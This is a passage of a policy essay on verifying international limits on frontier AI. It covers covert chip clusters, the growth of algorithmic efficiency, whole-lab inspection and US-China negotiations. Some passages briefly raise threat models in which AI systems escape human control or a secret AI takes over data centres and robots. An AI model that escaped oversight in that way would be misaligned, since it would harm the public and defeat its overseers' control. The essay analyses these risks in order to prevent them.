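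Even perfectly enforced chip controls would leave room for a lot of research. Peter Barnett, another member of MIRI's team, studied how much computing power went into developing the techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. MIRI reports that about two-thirds of the innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide, and about two-thirds used fewer than 10²² operations in total. That research would produce better algorithms, which would steadily reduce the number of chips needed for a violation and make hidden clusters harder to find.

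Barnett's figures come from the historical record, so they are better founded than the guesses about hidden chips. But the sample includes only ideas that leading developers went on to use, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites evidence that the benefits of several of the most important innovations differ between small and large scale. To test its ideas properly, a secret group would need either a bigger cluster, which would be easier to find, or monitored chips, where inspectors could review the training code for unfamiliar methods.

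People who want to slow AI disagree about how much this matters. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, one critic objected that limits on giant data centres would not stop researchers from finding and publishing an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. Another participant replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Plan A proposes slowing such research but is cautious about restricting what researchers may tell each other, partly because the public needs that information to judge the risks.

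Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support limits on research, in four groups:

- Eight are aimed at secret projects. They include whistleblower rewards, interviews, international search warrants and sting operations.
- Twelve apply to declared organisations, such as today's AI companies. Inspectors could station auditors there or have software review the code.
- Five check what declared chips are doing, for example by reviewing training runs for new methods.
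- Three aim to keep dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence to work best against secret projects, and automated reviews to work best in declared organisations. Governments could start using whistleblowers and intelligence quickly, but most checks on what chips are doing need more research. Scher also estimates that a ban would cut the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law, but calls the figure speculative.

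None of these measures can work well until governments decide what to ban. Scher leaves that open, and MIRI admits that it has no good definition yet. Inspectors might have to decide whether an AI experiment was meant to make a permitted product cheaper to run or a future model more capable, and one experiment can do both. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar weakness, because it too makes legality depend on purpose. Scher also warns that governments could use these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

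For now, the small number of experts makes inspection easier. Scher, writing for MIRI, guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped work, progress in algorithms would fall to about a third of its present rate. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of 500 people. But AI companies are working to automate research, and Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need only a capable model and enough chips to run it, and would not have to recruit experts who might talk. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying limits on research.

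## What a hidden AI project could gain before it was caught

Half a million secret chips endanger other countries only if they can produce something dangerous before inspectors find them. The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, thinks that a covert project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead. If so, mediocre monitoring would probably be enough. Inspectors with an independent 20 percent chance of finding the project each year would have an 89 percent chance of finding it within ten years. If the project needed only two years, their chance of finding it in time would be 36 percent.

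### Why a covert project might need a decade

In the group's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and developers use roughly half of them for AI research. That total is plausible, because the world had about 20 million in 2026, and at 2.6-fold growth a year, the latest rate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity would grow tenfold in about two years and five months.

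The covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Its goal is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds a better successor more quickly than the last. *Plan A*, a list of open research questions from the AI Futures Project, gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in research computing makes this process six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times.

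The covert project has 1/200 of the computing that everyone else uses for research. Two hundred is about 10^2.3, so if the rule holds over that whole range, the project is slower by a factor of

6^2.3 ≈ 62.

The table applies the same rule to larger clusters, assuming that an open race would take one year.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Time if each tenfold cut slows progress 3.5 times | 6 times | 8 times |
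|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 18 years | 62 years | 120 years |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 10 years | 26 years | 44 years |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 7 years | 15 years | 24 years |

The middle row is the group's median estimate of what China could divert if it began a year before the deal and the United States carried out the plan competently. The estimate does not account for later detection. The last row corresponds to the 1.5 percent in Scott Alexander's introduction to the plan. Alexander reports that a project with that share would need "somewhere north of a decade", which fits the 15 years in the table.

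If the open race took only two months, the middle estimates would fall to about ten years for the smallest cluster and two and a half years for the largest.

The estimate also depends on three assumptions about the covert project:

- Computing power drives its progress. The AI Futures Project says that most of its uncertainty about the slowdown comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.
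- It learns little from others. Plan A makes companies publish their AI research, so many ideas would reach a covert project anyway. The group therefore wants legal progress to come mostly from adding chips, which a covert project cannot copy.
- Its chips wear out and it cannot replace them. A participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion thought that most would fail after about five years, but MIRI knows of no good estimate.

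Some critics reject the idea that superintelligence would be decisive. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes a gulf between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who, like him, do not. If Lee is right, a cheater would gain less, so weaker monitoring would deter it, but governments would also have less reason to want a limit.

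### What the same chips are worth five years later

The table above compares a covert project with an open race. A government that fears dangerous AI from any source also cares about what the hidden chips can do in absolute terms, and they can do more as software improves. Alexander counts this among the biggest risks to a long agreement. He warns in Astral Codex Ten that once a developer can train a dangerous AI on a university department's hardware, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and states that distrust each other could no longer make a deal.

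Estimates of the rate of improvement differ widely. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, finds that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compare two OpenAI models that scored 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam. In January 2025 o3 did it for 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did it for four hundredths of a cent. That is a fall of more than 80-fold a year, well above the 13-fold average.

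An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), found that the price of a given level of AI performance fell five- to tenfold a year. It attributed only about a threefold annual drop to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

The next table shows how many H100-equivalents a developer would have needed at the start of an agreement to match a fixed cluster of 500,000 later. The slow rate of algorithmic progress is threefold a year, and the fast rate is 13-fold. The first column assumes that the agreement halves the slow rate on a logarithmic scale, to about 1.7-fold a year. A participant in the Plan A discussion doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half.

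| Years after the start | Slow rate, halved | Slow rate | Fast rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 | 0.9 million | 1.5 million | 6.5 million |
| 2 | 1.5 million | 4.5 million | 85 million |
| 3 | 2.6 million | 14 million | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | 4.5 million | 41 million | 14 billion |
| 5 | 7.8 million | 122 million | 186 billion |

At the slow rate, the hidden cluster could do after five years what 122 million H100-equivalents could have done at the start, which is more than all the scenario's research computing in 2029. At the fast rate, it would pass that point in just over two years. Even if a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, after five years at the slow rate it could still do what 40 million could have done at the start.

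Efficiency gains also make cheating harder to find. Suppose a dangerous project needs 500,000 H100-equivalents when the agreement begins. After three and a half years at the slow rate, or 18 months at the fast rate, it would need only 10,000, which is about the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably detect.

The fast column probably exaggerates the danger, because Epoch AI measured the cost of using AI, while a covert project has to train it. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026) describes the result as a fall in inference spending, the cost of running a finished model. Developers can make answers cheap by training a small model to imitate a large one, but somebody still has to train the large one first. A covert project would also be stuck with its old chips, so it would miss the savings from better hardware, and price competition between AI companies would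 not help it. The same caution applies to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, which found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier, because running a model on such a chip is much easier than training it there.

Evidence on training itself is not entirely reassuring, though. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates how quickly the computing needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. Its figures for several levels imply a 16- to 26-fold drop each year, and its highest estimate is 60-fold. But a developer who is catching up can use the pioneers' ideas and their models' output. A covert project trying to go beyond every legal model would have no one to copy, and it would have to find its own improvements, whereas a whole industry produced the past ones.

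### Stolen models and automated researchers

A covert project that stole a leading model would avoid the cost of training one. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (2026), Lohn told a US congressional commission on China that Beijing's reasons for such theft were growing because leading models had begun to provide a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. He said outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. He also listed algorithms and the unwritten knowledge of how to train a model as possible targets.

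Plan A assumes that the two countries become confident in their defences against theft by January 2030 and then resume development. If they are not confident by then, they could stay paused for longer, but the plan requires them to agree eventually on whether theft is still possible. A covert project could also learn from the answers of a model it is allowed to use, a method called distillation. Plan A calls for better ways to limit what a project could gain from this.

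Once a project has a capable model, even a small share of the world's chips could run many copies of it. A commenter on the plan calculated that 1.5 million H100-equivalents perform as many operations as 1.5 to 6 million human brains, assuming a brain needs a million billion operations a second. That assumption is very uncertain, and today's models use computing differently from brains. Still, if AI could do the research, a covert project much smaller than the open industry might have a very large workforce.

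Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* whether automated research could speed up software progress so much that each advance would hasten the next. The latest tests suggest that AI cannot yet do AI research alone. In October 2026 Epoch AI asked whether AI could automate AI research and answered "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". In November it tested six models, including the two best on its capabilities index, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

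These results support the assumption of a slow covert project for now, but they provide little evidence about an agreement meant to last until 2040. In a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the plan's authors writes that covert projects would be "much more worrying" if the deal began after AI had automated coding. The author thinks starting a year before that, as in the scenario, looks very good, and starting earlier looks even better.

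### The leader's lost lead

A country that is ahead in AI can lose its lead by pausing, even if it catches every cheater. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan puts the American lead over China at perhaps eight months. Suppose both countries agree not to go beyond the best American model. China reaches that level legally eight months later, and it also runs a covert project 62 times slower than an open race. If inspectors expose the project after two years, it will have made about 12 days' worth of open progress. The United States would then lose about 20 times as much of its lead to legal catching up as to cheating, and better inspections would not reduce the larger loss.

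Plan A would narrow the gap further by publishing research and spreading chips around the world. By the figures in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the American share of the world's AI computing would fall from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent in 2040, while China's would rise from 8 to 20 percent. This would cut the American advantage from ten to one to less than two to one. Tom Davidson, who wrote the critique, worries that China could win if the deal then collapsed, but he thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of a Chinese win.

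Plan A accepts that the country falling behind has more reason to want a deal. Its critic doubts that even China would want one, since China leads in electricity, batteries and robots and may not expect to lose. The United States would give up its lead under an agreement, which makes the agreement less valuable to it even if China complies. The agreement would be worth accepting only if American leaders thought winning the race was itself very dangerous.

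### Ways to limit the gain from cheating

An agreement could let the honest side resume work as soon as it finds a breach. With 200 times as much research computing as the covert project, the honest side should soon regain the lead. Plan A would increase that advantage by letting the world's stock of chips grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

Davidson objects that these chips are "dry tinder" because everyone could use them to race if the deal collapsed. If each tenfold increase in computing speeds up an intelligence explosion about fivefold, an explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Companies would also have a stock of published but banned techniques that a cheater could adopt at once. Lifting the rules quickly would therefore keep the honest side from falling behind, but it would also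 bring on the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

Plan A proposes letting each country disable the other's chips. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips would also need regular coded permission from the other country to keep running. If either country cheated, the other could shut down or destroy its computing, and would expect the same in return. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

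Davidson doubts that threatening to destroy both sides' data centres would work, because the victim would have to detect the breach and act within days, before the cheater finished its model or copied it elsewhere. To stop the cheater from rebuilding, both sides might also have to destroy chip factories and much of their robot industry. Leaders who hesitated over this destruction for a few days could lose. The critic who doubts China's interest adds that radar can show that missiles are in the air, but a government would have to rely on disputed expert opinion to decide whether an AI breach justified destruction. One country might also trigger the destruction for an unrelated reason, such as depending less on chips than its rival. The AI Futures Project replies that muddling through with transparency and this threat would still be significantly better than no deal.

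The alternative is to limit chips and let software improve slowly. That leaves less computing power for a sudden race, but a covert project can copy software more easily. Davidson leans towards starting this way, since governments could add chips later but would struggle to give them up. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion would go further and dismantle the chip factories, which might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. Another participant, who helped write Plan A, replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage under that plan but might give a real one in a world that had stopped. The first participant answered that a secret AI in such a world would also have fewer robots and data centres to take over. Nobody has shown which effect is larger, and there may be a trade-off between making cheating less rewarding and making a collapse of the agreement less dangerous.

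Governments could also run a closely supervised project with about as many chips as they think a cheater has, to learn what the cheater might achieve. MIRI has mixed feelings about this idea. The project would reduce the uncertainty that builds up over a long halt, and it resembles companies hiring people to attack their own computer systems. But it would mean developing the technology that the agreement bans, and MIRI worries that "the good guys" would "chase a ghost off of a cliff". The project would also mislead governments if they guessed wrong about the number of hidden chips or what the cheater had stolen.

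A more modest agreement would drop the cap and aim only to give warning. In Daley's test case, countries would declare their large training runs. A cheater would gain only secrecy, since it could do the same work openly, and the leader would not have to stop. Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap, and it would not slow a dangerous race. Monitors would also have to find undeclared runs quickly. If they found one only after the developer had trained and copied the model, Daley writes, they would be providing "information, not a warning". Daley therefore wants checks during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that begin with extra inspections or a loss of market access.

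## The claim that AI limits cannot be verified, 2023 to 2026

People who say that AI limits cannot be verified may mean that there is nothing to count, that legal and illegal research look the same, that China would cheat, or that the tools do not exist yet. Some of them would oppose a limit even if inspectors could solve all these problems. From 2023 to 2026 they argued mostly about hypothetical agreements, because neither the US nor the Chinese government had publicly proposed one that would slow AI development.

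### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, but the letter did not explain how to verify it. That same month Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* AI chips would save occasional snapshots of the model they were training, and inspectors could later use the snapshots to check the developer's account of its work.

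Some of the best-known critics objected on grounds other than verification. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that a six-month pause would simply benefit China. Bill Gates asked who would stop and whether every country would agree to stop. Perfect monitoring would not have met either objection, because any laboratory with models weaker than GPT-4 could have caught up without breaking the pause, and monitoring could not have made an unwilling country take part. No leading laboratory paused, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, incorporated a new AI company, xAI, that same month.

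Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a different objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. By September 2026, he thought models were informative enough that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

### Nothing to count

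By 2026 verification had become a bigger part of the critics' case. Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that a treaty can count and cap. They argue that the same model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". According to a note at the end of their article, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, and they edited it. R Street had argued in May that AI has no equivalent of the tonnage limits in naval treaties, because a model's parameter count (the number of values that training adjusts) is a poor guide to what it can do.

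Supporters of limits reply that inspectors can count chips. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose that auditors obtain production and sales records from the leading chipmakers and compare them with the computing power each country declares. Satellite images and electricity data would provide a further check. Both authors work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research group.

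Dodge and Hochberg doubt that chips can be controlled this way, and point to leaks in American export controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services. But Dodge and Hochberg also want Washington to impose much stricter controls on the same chips, including those already in circulation. To enforce such controls against an unwilling China, a government would have to keep track of a great many chips. That would be easier if China declared its chips and let inspectors check.

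The example of the legal brief and the phishing campaign is a good argument against banning particular uses of AI, because no inventory would reveal those uses. It is a much weaker argument against limiting the size of training runs, because such a limit applies whatever the model is for.

### Telling banned research from permitted research

R Street's more serious complaint is that a lawful AI research programme would look the same as one that violated a treaty. It cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent.

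Choussat and Khoja would answer this by putting inspectors inside AI companies, an approach they call whole-lab inspection. American inspectors would work in Chinese laboratories and Chinese inspectors in American ones. They could question employees, examine hardware, and have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips were doing. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments, so inspectors could begin with existing systems. AI agents would search the records and pass anything suspicious to a person.

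The inspectors could then enforce several kinds of rule:

| Rule | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|
| No fully automated AI research | What the largest computing jobs are for, how long AI agents work on their own, and how much computing the company uses to run its own models internally |
| No high-stakes decisions by AI | Whether an AI system started a training run or approved a release |
| Limits on post-training, the later stage of training that builds particular skills | How much more capable the model became, and which skills the training data target |
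| Some data centres may run models but not train them | Whether engineers have refitted the site so that it cannot train new ones |

This is a good answer to R Street's argument for sites that inspectors can enter. Researchers usually leave code and messages that show what they were trying to learn, so inspectors would have evidence of the work's purpose as well as of the equipment.

Small experiments would be harder to police than big training runs. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors concentrate on the jobs that use the most computing. But Peter Barnett's study for MIRI showed that many important innovations need very few chips.

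Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs 20,000 jobs a week and that 40 of the smaller ones are banned experiments. Each week, inspectors read the 500 largest jobs and a random 500 of the other 19,500, which gives them a 65 percent chance of reading at least one banned experiment. If they recognise a banned experiment only one time in ten, their chance of catching the company falls to about 10 percent a week, but it rises to 93 percent over 26 weeks if each week is independent. Inspectors could therefore miss most of the experiments and still have a good chance of exposing a long programme.

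The records could also be false. Inspectors would rely heavily on systems built by the company they were inspecting, and perhaps on that company's AI agents to search those systems. A government could order a laboratory to keep a second set of logs, or move the banned work elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja compare an unapproved training run to a plane trying to take off without an air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison assumes that inspectors know where the training would take place. To find secret sites they would have to track chips, and they would probably miss some.

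### The cost in secrets

Choussat and Khoja are answering sceptics who assume that governments would reject any monitoring that exposed their secrets. Monitoring devices that protect secrets are not yet secure against a hostile state, which could make its chips appear to be doing different work, extract their secret keys or corrupt their data with lasers. Solving those problems might take years.

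Whole-lab inspection avoids the delay by giving up most of the secrecy. Choussat and Khoja think this would do little harm, because AI companies already keep secrets badly. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company chat systems, and foreign governments can bribe insiders or hack networks.

Leading AI companies may already have lost their secrets, but they do not behave as if they had. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, urges Washington to stop Chinese laboratories from copying American models through distillation, and hopes for an American lead of 12 to 24 months. A company with that aim is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors read its code.

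Those secrets could also help a covert project. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a year's worth of stolen ideas would let 300,000 hidden H100-equivalents do the work of 900,000. Choussat and Khoja expect a country's methods to leak to its rival anyway, so they would attribute little of this gain to inspection.

They also cite the American and Russian inspectors who entered each other's bases and counted nuclear warheads. But New START inspectors saw only covered warheads, whereas inspectors with access to an AI company's code would see how its systems were designed. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that such inspections could fail even if they provided more than enough monitoring, because neither side would think them safe.

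Governments could bar inspectors from reading the code and limit them to interviews and records of computing jobs. That would protect more secrets but make it harder for them to tell what an experiment was for.

### Chinese cheating and American law

Dodge and Hochberg argue that American courts would make American companies obey an AI treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They say Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat and because, being behind, it would gain from slowing everyone else down.

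Skeptics have a point about the difference between the United States and China. American employees, journalists and courts would probably expose a violation sooner than their Chinese counterparts, and Chinese regulators have little independence from the Communist Party. An agreement that left enforcement to each country's own regulators would therefore restrain the United States more. But this is also a reason to want foreign inspectors with equal access in both countries, who would not depend on Chinese courts to discover a breach.

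China has grounds for suspicion too. The United States ran secret biodefence projects while it belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, and a classified AI programme could stay hidden from American courts and newspapers for a long time.

Choussat and Khoja say an agreement would not depend on trust, because many of the dangers are shared. Mass unemployment, terrorists armed with new weapons and AI systems out of human control would harm both countries wherever they began. These shared dangers give China a reason to avoid an accident, but they may not restrain a government that thinks a lead in AI would be decisive, which is the case Dodge and Hochberg fear.

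Choussat and Khoja say that if a country refused or expelled inspectors, its rival could still slow its AI development through export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. These measures give the honest side a way to respond, which many arms agreements lacked. But Choussat and Khoja also warn that sabotage could escalate into wider conflict, one of the dangers a slowdown is meant to prevent.

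### Objections to any limit

Gallagher's test for reluctant governments, what they would do if the verification problem disappeared, also helps sort the critics. R Street supports talks with China and a crisis channel but opposes any drift toward "enforceable limits", because other countries could use them to catch up with or overtake the United States. It also warns that finance ministries might negotiate "verifiable metrics" and says the discussions must avoid such results "at all costs", whereas a critic mainly worried about undetected cheating would want verifiable metrics.

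Dodge and Hochberg would probably also oppose a limit that could be perfectly monitored. They conclude that "going as quickly as possible" is the only plausible way for the United States to keep its advantage. Perfect monitoring would address their fear of secret cheating but not their complaint that a limit helps the country that is behind.

These critics may still be right. A leading country can lose by accepting a limit even when its rival complies, as the last section's example of an eight-month lead showed. But engineers will not change the critics' minds by building better sensors. The critics would have to believe that an unrestricted race was dangerous enough to justify giving up some of the lead.

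### Supporters who want stronger proof

People who want to limit AI often agree that the tools for doing so are not ready. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who both work at an American national laboratory, argue that neither arms control diplomacy nor verification technology is prepared for military AI. They point out that INF inspectors could measure neutrons to distinguish Russia's banned SS-20 missile from the similar-looking but legal SS-25, and experts could check the result against an objective standard. No comparable test can show whether an AI system will cause harm, and researchers cannot yet examine a model's inner workings well enough to produce evidence that all specialists would accept. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, and they discuss openness about military AI research as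 an alternative for now.

Their argument applies mainly to rules about how a system behaves, and much less to a cap on computing power.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* calls for many more teams to design verification systems, so that governments have several options. Its model is the monitoring of nuclear tests. The United States' Project Vela developed ways to detect tests, and American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988.

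Some supporters set a high standard for verification because they think a single successful covert project could be catastrophic. Others hope good tools will persuade sceptics. Verification is a key part of MIRI's draft treaty, written by Scher and colleagues, because the parties do not trust each other. The treaty would also ban research that threatened to make the agreement unverifiable.

MIRI thinks that an open race to superintelligence could end in human extinction, so even an agreement that missed some hidden chips could be a large improvement. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but say the political will to do so does not yet exist. Choussat and Khoja likewise call a global slowdown "just a question of political will".

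The technical and political problems of verification are connected. A government might let foreigners count its chips but not read its companies' messages. Better tools could make an agreement acceptable by reducing what inspectors had to see, even if cruder methods would catch as many cheaters.

Supporters of limits who ask for verification tools first also take a political risk, because opponents can quote them as evidence that no limit is possible yet, even if existing methods would be enough for a modest one.

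### What the AI companies have proposed

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, proposes no limit on American AI development and does not discuss how to verify an international agreement. It favours tighter export controls and supports safety talks with Chinese experts, which it says would be most productive if the United States had a large lead. A large lead would strengthen Washington's bargaining position but also mean it had more to lose by accepting a limit.

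On 28 July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message, according to Choussat and Khoja. In that passage the employees asked for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate limit. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the number of signatories at over 1,300. It recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technology.

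In a September essay, Amodei proposed that leading companies give outside evaluators access like that of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei called the evaluators the key step for "verifiability", and said that any global coordination must take seriously "the challenges of verifying compliance". Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whether or not other companies did.

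Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all. Karpf adds in a summary of the piece that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Iklé's question about what happens after detection applies here, because an evaluator can report that a company has broken its promise, but someone else has to penalize the company.

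To support an international agreement, evaluators would also have to satisfy foreign governments. Amodei's example of an evaluator is METR, an American organisation, and the Chinese government would have little reason to trust its assessments of American companies. The arrangement could still show how much an inspector inside a laboratory can see, which nobody has yet tested between rival states.

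Later in September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents. Such measurements could help verification, since two countries cannot check a limit on capability until they agree how to measure it.

On 30 November both companies published more specific plans. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined American legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI systems could build their own successors, and pace the most advanced development more generally. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which it could do without checking on anyone else.

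Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei answers the worry about China by saying that the United States has other ways to slow China down, including export controls, and a big enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. On that view, the United States could adopt a moderate limit without waiting for a verified agreement with China.

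But Amodei would support a full pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. This may be consistent with the November essay, which considered pausing under present conditions. The demand for a "verifiable" freeze remains vague, though, until somebody says how small a hidden project inspectors would have to find, and how quickly. The 2023 letter left the same questions open.

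In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would have to show adequate safeguards before moving past each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their suggested measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

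Perplexity is at least a number that inspectors could check, but only if a developer let them test its best model, and a developer could hide a stronger model than the one it submitted. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. Unlike most of the debate over AI limits, this exchange concerned a particular measurement.

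### What governments have agreed

American policy has mostly moved away from binding limits. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. An executive order of June 2026 asked developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. It therefore sets no American limit that a foreign government could verify.

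China has called for more international cooperation on AI and is building its own institution for it, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026. Dodge and Hochberg see it as a way for Beijing to set the rules. Its stated purpose is to deepen cooperation on innovation, which is very different from a treaty that limits AI and provides for inspections.

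Washington and Beijing have also negotiated directly. Before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They reached no binding agreement, and Trump said of regulating advanced AI that he would "leave it exactly where it is" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026).

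In a speech in November, Bessent said the new dialogue would include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Either government can take part without proving anything about its own research. Regularly reporting incidents and comparing tests could still make later monitoring easier, and officials could use the dialogue to plan verification, as IFP recommends.

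Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump also said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

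### Whether verification was the obstacle

There is no public evidence that a demand for airtight verification has blocked an AI agreement. In 1963 and 1999, politicians debated how well they could verify specific nuclear test bans. The United States and China do not yet have a specific AI agreement to debate. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Better inspections would not remove that objection.

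The Shenzhen understanding also suggests that verification was not the first obstacle. By Bessent's account, the two leaders agreed that a person should always take part in military decisions, even though outsiders would find it extremely hard to check whether one had. The promise was vague and demanded little of them, so they may have seen no need for proof. They would probably want much more proof before accepting a limit on training, which could end one country's lead.

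Doubts about verification may still have done harm earlier, by discouraging governments from proposing limits at all. Officials who expect China to cheat undetected have little reason to draft a treaty, and when nobody drafts one, there is no record of why. Amodei's condition for a pause and the employees' request for tools both suggest that better verification would increase support for limits, at least within the industry. It is harder to tell whether it would change the two presidents' minds.

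A specific offer would provide better evidence of whether verification is the obstacle. One government could propose a limit, say how large a violation inspectors would have to find and how soon, and offer to accept the same inspections. If the other refused only because the inspections were too weak or too intrusive, verification would clearly be the obstacle. By early December 2026, neither government had publicly made such an offer.
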